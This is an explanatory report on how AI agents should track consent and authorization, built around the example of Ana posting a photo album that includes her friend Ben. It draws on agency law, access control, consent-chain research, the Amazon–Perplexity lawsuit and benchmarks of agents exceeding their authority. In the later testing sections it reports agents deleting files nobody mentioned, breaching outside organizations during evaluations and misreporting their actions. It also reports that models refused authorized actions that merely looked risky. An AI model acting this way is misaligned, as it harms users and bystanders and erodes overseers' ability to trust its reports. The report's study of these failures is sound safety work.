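|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Ana asks for the whole album, and Ben agrees to his photo | Nobody |
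| Yes | No | Ana asks for the whole album, but Ben has refused | Ben |
| No | Yes | Ben tells the agent to go ahead, but Ana asked only for a draft | Ana |
| No | No | The agent posts a folder that Ana is still sorting and Ben has never heard of | Ana and Ben |

A single "permission" variable could not tell the agent whether Ben had refused or Ana had wanted only a draft. The agent needs a second entry in its record, x_Ana, for what Ana has authorized, and a second cost:

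c_Ana(s, x, a) = 1 if action a goes beyond what x_Ana authorizes, and 0 otherwise.

With a budget of zero for each cost, the agent posts only when both people have said yes.

### Three doctrines from agency law

Courts have long had to decide when one person's act counts as another's. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, sets out three doctrines that are relevant to Ana's side. Under the Restatement, only a person can legally be an agent, and a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it. For software, then, the doctrines are models that a designer can borrow from.

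An agent has *actual authority* when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to act as it does. An instruction to post the holiday album covers incidental steps such as resizing the pictures, but not buying a new web address. A designer can apply this test by asking what a reasonable person with Ana's instructions would have concluded, without having to decide whether software has beliefs.

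Actual authority ends when the agent has notice that the principal has revoked it. This rule fairly divides the risk of a lost message between Ana and the assistant she chose. It is less fair to Ben, who chose neither Ana nor the assistant, so an agent that misses his withdrawal of consent still wrongs him, even if it has a good excuse.

An agent has *apparent authority* when somebody it deals with reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that it has authority. Suppose Ana tells a printing company that her agent places orders for her, and privately tells the agent to spend no more than £60. If the agent orders £90 worth of prints, Ana has to pay, because the printer couldn't have known about the limit. This doctrine applies quite well to software, since it depends on what Ana communicated and what the printer believed. It also means Ana should tell the printer when she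 stops using the agent.

Apparent authority doesn't justify the agent's action toward Ben. It protects people who rely on an agent's authority, and Ben isn't relying on anything. It doesn't let Ana speak for Ben either, because the agent's belief that she does would have to come from something Ben said or did, and only Ana said "Ben won't mind."

A principal *ratifies* an unauthorized act by accepting it afterwards, knowing the material facts, and the act then has the same legal effect as if the principal had authorized it. This doctrine is risky to copy into a cost function, because an agent can learn to count on it. Suppose the agent wants to buy storage that Ana would approve nine times in ten. The storage is worth 3 to her if she approves and nothing otherwise, and asking her first subtracts 1. An unauthorized purchase carries a penalty of 5, which her ratification cancels. Buying first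 is then worth

0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2,

while asking first is worth 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7, so the agent buys first. If the penalty stands whatever Ana says later, buying first is worth 2.7 − 5 = −2.3, and the agent asks. Ratification should therefore change what the agent still owes Ana, but not the cost it recorded when it acted.

Ana's ratification can't repair a breach of Ben's claim. Under the Restatement, ratification has no effect where it would diminish rights that outsiders had already acquired in the subject matter. The rule probably wasn't written for cases about holiday photos, but the principle applies here. Ben can waive enforcement of his claim, as described earlier.

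Agency law also requires loyalty: an agent must act for the principal's benefit, not its own or anyone else's. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites Riedl and Desai's argument that computer science has under-theorized both loyalty and relations with third parties, although both are central to legal agency. The album raises both issues. If the company that supplies Ana's agent earns a commission from one printer, the agent may be disloyal to Ana by choosing that printer when another would serve her better. But even perfect loyalty to Ana would not protect Ben. A human assistant who trespasses on a neighbour's land at an employer's request is still liable to the neighbour. For the same reason, an agent needs a cost for Ben's claim.

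### Passing authority along a chain

Suppose Ana lets her agent use thirty pictures, post on her page and spend up to £60 until Sunday, and it engages a layout agent to arrange the pages. Under the Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent only if it has authority to do so. It can pass on only the authority it has. Ana's agent might let the layout agent read the thirty pictures until Friday, without posting or spending anything. If the layout agent then gives a third program access until Monday, that program must still stop on Friday.

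Writing S₀, S₁ and S₂ for the scopes that Ana, her agent and the layout agent grant, the program at the end of the chain has at most

S₀ ∩ S₁ ∩ S₂,

the part that all three scopes share, until the earliest of their expiry dates. Security researchers call this narrowing *attenuation*.

Ben's consent needs its own chain, because he gave permission to Ana's agent and his claim against the layout agent is separate. He probably doesn't care which program arranges the page, but he may well care if the layout agent belongs to another company that keeps a copy of his photo. It makes sense to treat a program that Ana's agent runs privately as part of that agent, and to require Ben's explicit permission before his photo goes to anyone else's program.

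Agents that each stay within their own limits can together exceed what a person authorized. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent with authority to buy one item that delegates to two purchasing agents, each with a limit of one, and together they buy two. Similarly, if Ben allows one picture of himself, two layout agents could each choose one and exceed his consent. The remedy is a shared count of the uses that remain, which each agent must reserve from before acting. An agent must check the count and reserve from it in one indivisible step, or two agents could both claim the last picture.

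Revoking authority stops only what has not yet happened. If Ana revokes a grant, her agent can block further access to the folder, but it needs a website's cooperation to cancel a request it has already sent there. Zhou and Zhang also consider a request that times out, so nobody knows whether it succeeded. Suppose Ben withdraws while his photo is uploading and the connection drops. Blocking a second attempt doesn't show that the first one failed, so the agent has to check the page and remove the photo if it is there.

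Several principals may also share one agent. If Ana and Carla are making the album together, they could agree that either may authorize a post, or that both must. The difference matters most when one of them withdraws her approval. Zhou and Zhang's system, VERA, retains access to a shared agent while at least one independent path of authorization remains valid. That suits an album for which either woman can authorize posts. If both must approve, the agent has to stop as soon as one of them withdraws. Neither arrangement makes Ben a principal, and his claim remains even if both women approve.

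### An authorization framework, and where Ben fits in it

Many websites already let people delegate access through OAuth, a standard under which a user gives an application a token that lists what it may do. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that a token's contents are fixed once a server issues it, and that passing authority from agent to agent requires nested tokens. They instead treat delegation as a contract whose conditions a system checks every time the agent acts.

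They set six requirements. An agent should have its own identity and not pose as its user. It should act only under a delegation, and the system should check both its identity and its delegated authority at each request. The system should also keep a record for later review, take account of circumstances such as time and place, and reuse the organization's existing access rules.

The framework stores permissions as relations in a graph. Each entry has the form (o, ℓ, x), where o is an object, ℓ a relation and x the person, program or other object that stands in that relation to it. For the album, a designer might write:

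- (photo, publisher, Ana);
- (photo, publisher, Ana's agent), on condition that it is before Sunday.

For each object and relation, the system works out a set of users, and a request succeeds if the requester belongs to it:

Check(u, ℓ, o) is true if and only if u ∈ Users(o, ℓ).

The condition is part of the agent's entry, so on Monday the check ignores that entry and nobody has to revoke a token. Ibrahim and Li add these delegation rules to an organization's existing ones, and a request must pass both. An agent therefore can't open a file that its user couldn't open.

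Ben does not appear in this graph. Ana's storage service lists her as the file's owner, so she passes the check and so does her agent, acting through her. Reusing existing access rules saves much work, but it also keeps the assumption behind them that whoever holds a file may decide what happens to it.

The graph can be extended to include him, using operations that Ibrahim and Li already take from Google's authorization system, Zanzibar. The designer adds each claim as an object. A picture of Ben and Carla then points to "Ben's claim" and "Carla's claim", and each claim points to everyone who owes the corresponding duty. The rule for publishing becomes

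may publish = publishers − everyone who owes a duty under a claim on this photo.

Ana's agent stays outside this set while either claim points to it, whatever Ana has granted. Ben's consent removes the link from his claim to the agent, but Carla's claim still blocks it until she consents too. The system must let only the holder of a claim remove its link. If Ana can edit the whole graph as its administrator, she has in practice the power to waive Ben's and Carla's claims, which she lacks in Hohfeld's scheme.

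### How consent degrades along a chain

Even when every agent in a chain has the correct permissions, the final act may be one that nobody agreed to. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* describes a resident who tells a household robot to "keep the house tidy". The robot delegates the kitchen to a second robot, which arranges for a third to dispose of expired items. Each robot might have interpreted the instruction reasonably, but most people would not take "tidy" to mean that a machine may throw their things away.

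The paper represents this loss as

Cᵢ = fᵢ(Cᵢ₋₁, δᵢ, εᵢ),

where Cᵢ is the consent that remains after step i, δᵢ is the gap between what one agent meant and what the next understood, and εᵢ is whatever has changed since the person agreed. The formula is a way of organizing the problem and not something to calculate. Consent degrades because time passes, because vague wording leaves each agent room to interpret, and because later agents can't see the conversation in which the person set conditions. With robots, many mistakes are also physically irreversible.

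The paper's proposed remedy, CoRVE, compares each delegation with the detailed consent record described earlier. One of its measures is *scope creep*, the share of an agent's assumed permissions that the original consent didn't cover. If Ben agreed to six viewers and the last agent's list has ten, including those six, scope creep is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. If the list has just one extra viewer, scope creep is about 0.14, but showing Ben's photo to that viewer still breaches his claim. Scope creep can therefore help detect drift along a chain of delegations, but it can't replace c_Ben.

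CoRVE also combines four risks, each between 0 and 1, into a score Γ. In the paper's worked example,

Γ = 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × time elapsed + 0.2 × length of chain + 0.2 × ambiguity.

A patient has agreed to "daily care". Three hours and three delegations later, a bedside robot is about to give the patient medicine. Giving the medicine scores 0.24 + 0.075 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.495, which is above the threshold of 0.45, so the robot must ask the patient again. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot can do that without asking again.

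Applied to the album, the same weights show a weakness. Suppose Ben said "Sure, use my pictures", which is very ambiguous, at 0.8. Ana can delete posts, so irreversibility is 0.3. A tenth of the permitted time has passed, and the chain is at 0.4 of its maximum length. The score is

0.12 + 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.38,

and the agent posts the photo, although nobody knows whether Ben meant this one. Ambiguity can never add more than 0.2, so low risks elsewhere outweigh it, much as Ana's enjoyment outweighs a small penalty. A score like this is better suited to deciding when to confirm consent that clearly covers the act. CoRVE applies one firm rule of this kind itself, since an irreversible action always requires fresh consent, whatever the score. The paper presents the framework as conceptual, with weights that still need testing, and it does not yet model withdrawal.

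### What a signature proves

Records of authority are of little use if anyone can forge them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses *mandates*, which are cryptographically signed digital records. When Ana is present, she signs a cart mandate that lists the exact items and price. If she wants the agent to buy something while she is away, she signs an intent mandate beforehand that sets limits, such as a maximum price. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

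Ana's device signs a record by combining it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature, though this check proves less than people may assume.

| Question | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|
| Has anyone altered the record since? | No |
| Which key signed it? | The one that matches the public key |
| Did Ana herself use the key? | Only as far as her device keeps other people out |
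| Did she understand what she was signing? | Nothing |
| Is the mandate still in force? | Nothing; Ana may have revoked it, or the agent may have used it up |
| Was this hers to authorize? | Nothing |
| Did Ben consent? | Nothing, unless he signed a record of his own |

If Ana later denies ordering six printed albums, her signature on the order is excellent evidence against her, but it isn't evidence that Ben agreed to appear in them.

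Even an accurate mandate can lose its limits on the way to the system that enforces them. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one summary to one person, Alice. The agent's software records this correctly and then issues a credential that says only "may send mail". The mail service checks the credential, finds it valid and would deliver anything to anybody. They conclude that every effect the credentials and checks allow must be one that the approved policy permits:

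effects the system allows ⊆ effects the policy permits.

If Ben consented to a post that only six friends can see, and the website's token permits posting without limiting the audience, the agent's own software has to check the audience before sending the request.

Ben could sign a consent record too, listing the audience, the end date and a digital fingerprint of the file. That would stop Ana from swapping in another picture. But correcting the red-eye changes the fingerprint, so a strict check would reject an edit that his consent surely covers. The same check would accept the original file with a humiliating caption, unless the record mentioned captions. The signature protects the wording of Ben's consent, but somebody still has to interpret it.

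### Why text in a file confers no authority

Agents read web pages, emails and documents as they work, and some of that text is phrased as an instruction. Suppose the agent finds a note in the album folder that reads "Everyone pictured has agreed to publication". Anybody might have written it. In Hohfeld's terms, the note is at best evidential. It could give the agent a reason to look for Ben's actual reply, but it doesn't change anyone's duties.

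The same holds for instructions about Ana's affairs. Zhou and Zhang contrast a trusted directory that supplies an approved recipient's address with a retrieved document containing an instruction to copy in somebody else. Looking up the address helps the agent carry out a choice the user has already made, whereas adding a recipient would be a new choice. Authority comes from a person entitled to give it, so text does not gain authority by entering the agent's context, however official it sounds. A designer therefore needs to record where each piece of information came from and which decisions its source may influence.

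If the agent asks a source whether a draft is approved for release, the answer controls whether confidential material leaves the organization, even if the source can reply only "yes" or "no". Ana can, however, authorize the agent in advance to follow a text. If she tells it to take the captions from Carla's list, the list determines the captions but not who sees the album.

### When the user agrees and the platform refuses

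The website that hosts Ana's album may also have a claim, since her agent uses its servers. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is the most prominent dispute of this kind. Perplexity is an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon wants to keep the assistant off its site, even though the customers want it to shop for them.

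Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of covertly accessing private customer accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to protect its advertising, which AI agents don't look at. Amazon also claims that Perplexity disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser (Engadget, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*).

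In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that the agent's actions violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal computer-hacking law. Her preliminary injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, it also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained there. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order within days. Several groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) and Mozilla, supported Perplexity on appeal.

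On 4 August the appeals court vacated the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. The court read "access" as entering a computer system and held that only a person, not a software tool, does this. The customer, rather than Perplexity, had therefore accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. The court reached the same conclusion under California's equivalent law. It added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

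The court treats the assistant as the customer's tool, much as the Restatement treats programs as instruments. But the court decided who entered Amazon's computers under one kind of statute, and did not find that Amazon consented. A customer's permission doesn't replace Amazon's consent, just as Ana's doesn't replace Ben's. Amazon does let customers use their accounts, so the remaining dispute is whether their permission to shop themselves extends to shopping through an agent.

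Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place. Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, just after it blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, with a notice that unauthorized agents violate the conditions of use its customers have accepted. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that on 1 December a judge dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. The courts have not yet given a final answer on whether Amazon may turn away agents that its customers have chosen.

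Amazon says applications that buy things for people from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which restaurants can decline to work with. It also says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

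*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) makes the best-developed case for the users. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy exercise privileges the holder already has. The user can revoke this authority, and the agent acts as the user's representative and may do only what the user could do by hand. On this view, the platform keeps its servers and its rules about what users may do, but it no longer has unlimited power to stop them from using an agent to do it.

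Zhang and Xu use an economic model to compare three arrangements for admitting agents to a platform. If the platform decides, it can shut an agent out after users and developers have invested in it, so they invest too little. If users decide, developers neglect harms that fall on the platform and on other people. Under the arrangement Zhang and Xu favour, *certified delegation*, the platform must admit an agent that meets standards for authorization, revocation, auditing, data use and request rates, and may refuse any agent that does not. Their simulations show how certified delegation could reduce losses, but do not estimate its effects in any real dispute.

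Much depends on what Amazon has a claim to. It plainly has a claim over its servers, and it has good reason to refuse agents that overload them or mishandle customer data. Its interest in showing people advertisements looks more like the interest of Carla's former boyfriend, who dislikes the album but has no claim against it. Customers' agreement to the conditions of use adds little moral weight if they had no real choice, though it may matter a great deal in contract law. Certification would protect Perplexity only if its agent identified itself, because a platform can't check the credentials of a program it mistakes for a person.

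A designer can act before the courts rule. If Ana's website forbids automated posting, the agent can prepare the album and leave her to post it. This takes her a minute and keeps the agent from deciding for itself that it can ignore the website's ban.

### Permission to test and consent to enter

The same confusion of roles can occur inside AI companies. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI's agents entered a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

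A company that tests an agent is its principal for the test. The company can authorize the agent to attack only systems that it owns or whose owners have agreed to be attacked. Even if a tester had told an agent that everything it could reach was part of the exercise, that would have described only the tester's intentions, and the three organizations would still have had their claims. People whose records are held by a health insurance portal may also have claims, which the portal's operator can't waive for them.

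Every system the agent can reach therefore needs an owner in the list of duties and a consent entry that starts at "not asked". A tester's instructions may change the principal's entry, such as x_Ana, but only the system's owner may change the owner's entry. If the agent can't establish who owns a system, it should treat entering that system as forbidden. The agent could still be misled if a test wrongly lists an outside system as the tester's own, so the people who set up the test have to check the list against the real owners.

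### People outside the arrangement

The organizations in these cases could complain once they learned what had happened, but many people affected by an agent never find out that one was involved. Shi and DiFranzo examined how well public documents account for these people. Of their 63 sources on systems that act for users, 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They coded whether particular controls were clearly visible to a reader of each source.

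| What a reader could clearly see | Sources out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Which tools the agent acts through | 40 |
| Records of what it did | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A checkpoint before consequential actions | 6 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for someone to challenge the action | 1 |

Nearly half of the sources clearly acknowledged effects on third parties, but only one clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it concerned the design of AI systems in general. In the study's example, an airline agent changes a booking for several travellers. The customer who gave the instruction can ask the agent what happened, but another passenger may have no access to the conversation, no reference number and no idea whom to contact.

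Shi and DiFranzo call the underlying problem the *reduced-supervision paradox*. An agent is useful because people can stop watching it, but the less they watch it, the more they rely on permissions, records and repair procedures. If those are missing, the people harmed by the agent's mistakes have to find and prove them.

The counts cover only what the documents describe, and companies may have controls they don't mention. The researchers also chose sources rich in technical detail, and one person coded them without a second coder to check the work. The figures therefore can't show how often real agents leave people without recourse, but they do suggest that designers write much more about what agents do than about how an outsider could object.

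When the agent posts Ben's photo, it can send him a short notice of what it posted, who can see it, who authorized the post and which permission from him it relied on. The notice can also include a reference number and a way to reach a person. Ben should be able to use the notice without an account on Ana's website. If his consent was never recorded, or somebody forged it, this may be his first chance to say so.

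In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) expect that tracing who did what will become harder with each step in a long chain of delegated tasks. More detailed records would make it easier, but Jenkins and colleagues also warn that such records can become a form of surveillance. A complete log of the album would show whom Ana photographed, who refused to appear and perhaps why. Ben needs to see the entries about himself, and he has a claim that Ana's other friends not see them.

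## Testing whether an agent stays within consent and authorization

Notices and logs help Ben only after the agent has posted something. To find mistakes earlier, a designer has to test the system before Ana uses it. The cost function is the easiest part to test, because the designer doesn't have to simulate any friends and the function always returns the same number for the same input.

### Changing only the consent

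The basic test keeps the action and its effects fixed and changes only the consent. In every case below, the agent would post the same picture of Ben on Ana's page for the same six friends. The tester sends the messages for each case, lets the update rule process them, and reads the cost of posting.

| What has happened | Correct cost of posting | What a wrong cost would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ben agreed to this post | 0 | His consent has no effect |
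| Nobody has asked Ben | 1 | The record treats silence as permission |
| Ben refused | 1 | The update rule counts any reply as a yes |
| Ben agreed and then withdrew | 1 | The record keeps his first answer |
| Ana agreed on Ben's behalf | 1 | Ana can lift a duty owed to Ben |
| Ben agreed to a birthday album, but Ana is advertising her business | 1 | The record or the action leaves out the purpose |

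An agent that never posts Ben's photo handles five of these six cases correctly, so a simple percentage would make it look better than it is. It is better to pair each forbidden case with the permitted one and give credit only when the agent gets both right. An agent that never posts then scores 0 out of 5, and so does one that always posts. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) uses similar contrasts to test the programs that review agents' actions. For example, a refund is acceptable while the agent's delegation is active and forbidden after somebody revokes it.

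Once the costs are right, the tester runs the agent itself through the same cases. If posting after a refusal has a cost of 1 and the agent posts anyway, the fault lies in how the designer enforces the cost. Such a fault can be easy to miss, because a penalty may be large enough to stop the agent from posting one photo but too small to stop it from posting another that Ana values more. The tester should therefore keep the refusal fixed and raise the photo's value to her.

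An agent with a positive budget may override refusals at random. If it overrides half of them, a tester has a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one override in five refusals. If it overrides one in a hundred, the tester needs 299 refusals for a 95 per cent chance. Where the budget is written in the code, reading it is quicker than testing.

An agent can also pass for the wrong reason. Suppose Ben is in swimming trunks in every photo he has refused and in a winter coat in every photo he has allowed. An agent that merely avoids embarrassing pictures would appear to respect his consent. *AgentBoundary* (2026) addresses this with 4,000 tasks in groups of four, which vary how risky an action looks separately from whether the agent may take it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) reports that models tested on *AgentBoundary* blocked unauthorized actions well but often refused authorized ones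 that looked risky. Such a model might leave out a swimming photo even if Ben had agreed to it.

Withdrawal of consent needs an extra test when several agents share the work. Jenkins and colleagues point out that after a user revokes consent, another agent may keep acting on it, and recipients may already have stored the data. The tester should withdraw Ben's consent after the layout agent has received his photo and check what both agents do.

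### How language models respond to matched cases

Pochampally's benchmark applies the matched-pair method to language models. It has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In 48 pairs of scenarios, only one feature is meant to change: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo it, or whether other people will see the result. For example, one pair proposes the same calendar change in both scenarios, but in one the user asked to move a meeting and in the other the user asked only to look for conflicts.

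When the user hadn't requested the action, each of the ten models' rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. This is a bad sign for an album, since Ben's consent is largely about who sees him. But the visibility pairs came from only three kinds of situation, so the models might respond more in others.

The benchmark also shows why a high overall score can mislead. Pochampally wrote a three-line rule that looks for certain words, such as those that suggest risk. The rule agreed with human judges on 69.1 per cent of scenarios, more than eight of the ten models did. Yet its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19 per cent), while the models responded as intended in 46 to 71 per cent.

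A tester can't rely on asking a model what it would do, because every model tested asked the user less often when carrying out a task with tools than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5 per cent of its judgements but ended only 4.2 per cent of the tasks with a question. The two settings differed in several ways, so Pochampally can't say what caused the drop.

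Three models did much better on cases where a written policy determined the answer, deciding correctly at least 97 per cent of the time. Since they can follow a clear rule, their difficulty seems to be working out what the user has authorized.

Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found a similar contrast with programming agents. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the user had authorized. The agent never went beyond its task when the prompt included this statement, but did so in 17.1 per cent of cases when it was missing, for example by deleting files the user hadn't mentioned. They conclude that an agent can match its actions to the wording of a stated limit without working out the limit for itself. A test that always states the limit will therefore make the agent look more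 careful than it is when users leave it unstated, as they usually do.

The surrounding software matters too. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in the same experiments (about 7,500 runs), agents took substantially more unrequested actions in products that let them continue by default than in one that asked before continuing.

### AuthorizationBench

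Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested agents on longer tasks based on real failures. (This is Zhiping Zhang, not the Zhang who studied how robots should choose their questions.) Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, starts from 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its principal hadn't authorized. They describe each case with an *authorization contract*,

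𝒜 = (I, C, O),

where I is the principal's instruction, C lists what would count as completing the task, and O lists the actions that went beyond the instruction in the original case. In one example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent finds the answer, which satisfies C, but it also posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account, which is in O. The benchmark judges the two separately, so this run counts as both a completed task and a breach.

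The researchers turned the 44 cases into tasks and created 242 more by changing the setting, the consequences or the pressure on the agent, for a total of 286. The test environment doesn't block forbidden actions, because being able to delete a file is different from having permission to delete it. Each task can still be completed using only permitted actions. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses proposals that go too far, but never volunteers where the limit is.

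The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each with low and high reasoning effort. Each model ran in three *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps. This gave 24 configurations and 6,864 runs in total. Another model judged the runs. A person checked 100 of them and agreed with its verdict on breaches in 97.

Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2 per cent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 per cent for GLM 5.3, both with high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness. The harness also affected the rate, which for GPT-5.6 Sol was 13.5 per cent in OpenAI's and 18.9 per cent in Anthropic's.

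Agents could finish a task and still breach their instructions. Of the 6,327 completed runs, 1,209 (19.1 per cent) contained a breach. Some agents exceeded their authorization without finishing the task. When asked to find a sales target in its workspace, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the user's home directory, read a private finance file there, and ran out of steps.

Zhang and colleagues made four further comparisons.

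| Comparison | Breach rates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% | No significant difference |
| Breach causes direct harm or does not | 17.9% and 20.8% | No significant difference |
| Malicious injection or ordinary pressure | 17.6% and 23.5% | Significant difference |
| Agent consulted its principal first or did not | 14.0% and 21.6% | Significant association |

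For the comparison on harm, the researchers used 91 pairs of tasks in which the forbidden action either caused a direct safety or privacy harm or caused none. Suppose an agent that should only recommend emails for deletion deletes some itself, and all of them are advertisements. The user has lost nothing of value, but the agent has still made a decision that the user had kept for themselves. This agent would pass a test that checks only for damage, and across the whole benchmark such a test would miss 36.6 per cent of the breaches.

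The comparison between malicious injections and ordinary pressure used 87 pairs. A malicious injection is text that an attacker plants to command a forbidden action or to mislead the agent about what it may do, like a false note in the album folder that everyone has agreed. Ordinary pressure comes from the task itself, like a message from Carla that her grandmother is waiting to see the pictures. Agents exceeded their authorization more often under ordinary pressure, perhaps because developers train models specifically to resist injections. A tester who only plants false notes will therefore miss many situations in which an agent oversteps.

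Agents consulted the simulated user before finishing in 31.8 per cent of runs, and those runs contained fewer breaches. The association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and kind of task. However, it does not establish that asking prevents breaches, because the agents chose when to ask. An agent is more likely both to ask about a limit and to respect it if the limit is easy to notice, so these runs could have had fewer breaches even if the answers made no difference. Researchers could test this by requiring a question in a random half of the runs and comparing the two halves.

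The researchers started from cases in which agents had already gone wrong and added pressure, so the overall rate of 19.2 per cent doesn't show how often agents exceed their authorization in the tasks people give them. They also looked only for the breaches listed in each contract, so the score leaves out any others. The tasks had a five-minute limit, so we can infer little from them about an agent that manages Ana's pictures for a year.

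*ScopeBench* (2026) illustrates how much a narrow check can miss. It gives agents security exercises in which they look for a hidden piece of text, called a flag, first without limits and then with a stated scope. One check looks at whether the agent obtained the flag by forbidden means, so it can miss an agent that breaks the rules but never finds the flag, or finds it and doesn't submit it. A second check, in which a model read everything the agent had done, found 331 more violations in runs with no submitted flag. For the album, the tester should likewise look at more than the finished page, because an agent may send Ben's photo to another company's program and then leave the photo off the page.

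### What developers report

Claude Code normally asks its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the riskier actions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the error rates of an early version.

| Test | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from ordinary use by Anthropic's staff | Blocking a harmless action | 0.4% |
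| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Letting the action through | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Letting the attempt through | 5.7% |

The 17 per cent figure is the most relevant to authorization, but it is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent to the action. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history. A classifier could misread Ben's "Sure, use my pictures" in the same way. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but no version improved its performance overall.

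An independent test produced much worse results. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers gave the agent 128 versions of four routine tasks, such as cancelling a job or deleting old branches of a project, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorized actions, or 81 per cent, partly because Anthropic designed the system so that some actions, such as edits to files within the project, never reach the classifier. But the classifier also missed 70 per cent of the unauthorized actions that did reach it. The earlier error rate came from different kinds of request, whereas the independent test deliberately used vague ones. A designer who wants to know how an agent will treat Ben's replies should therefore test it on replies as vague as those Ben would send.

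Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later compared auto mode with human review. A research company paid 1,053 testers to use the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of these commands, and auto mode stopped 89 per cent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests, which is direct evidence of the approval fatigue that Yan's 11-minute sessions were too short to show. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

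These figures are another reason to be cautious about AuthorizationBench's result on asking for permission. Its simulated user refuses every proposal that goes too far, while real users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but a tired user may approve nearly anything an agent asks to do.

The same announcement reports a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. One improvement was to check whether the agent was sending code to a public or private destination. An agent needs the same kind of check before it posts a photo that Ben has allowed only six friends to see.

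A test result for one model may not hold for the next. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra came out on 3 September, adds that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. The reasoning of such a model may not mention a breach, so testers have to look at what the model does.

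On 28 September, news came that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes problems with "scope authorization", in which the model went ahead without asking for permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. The model had also become more deceptive, at times misreporting what it had done.

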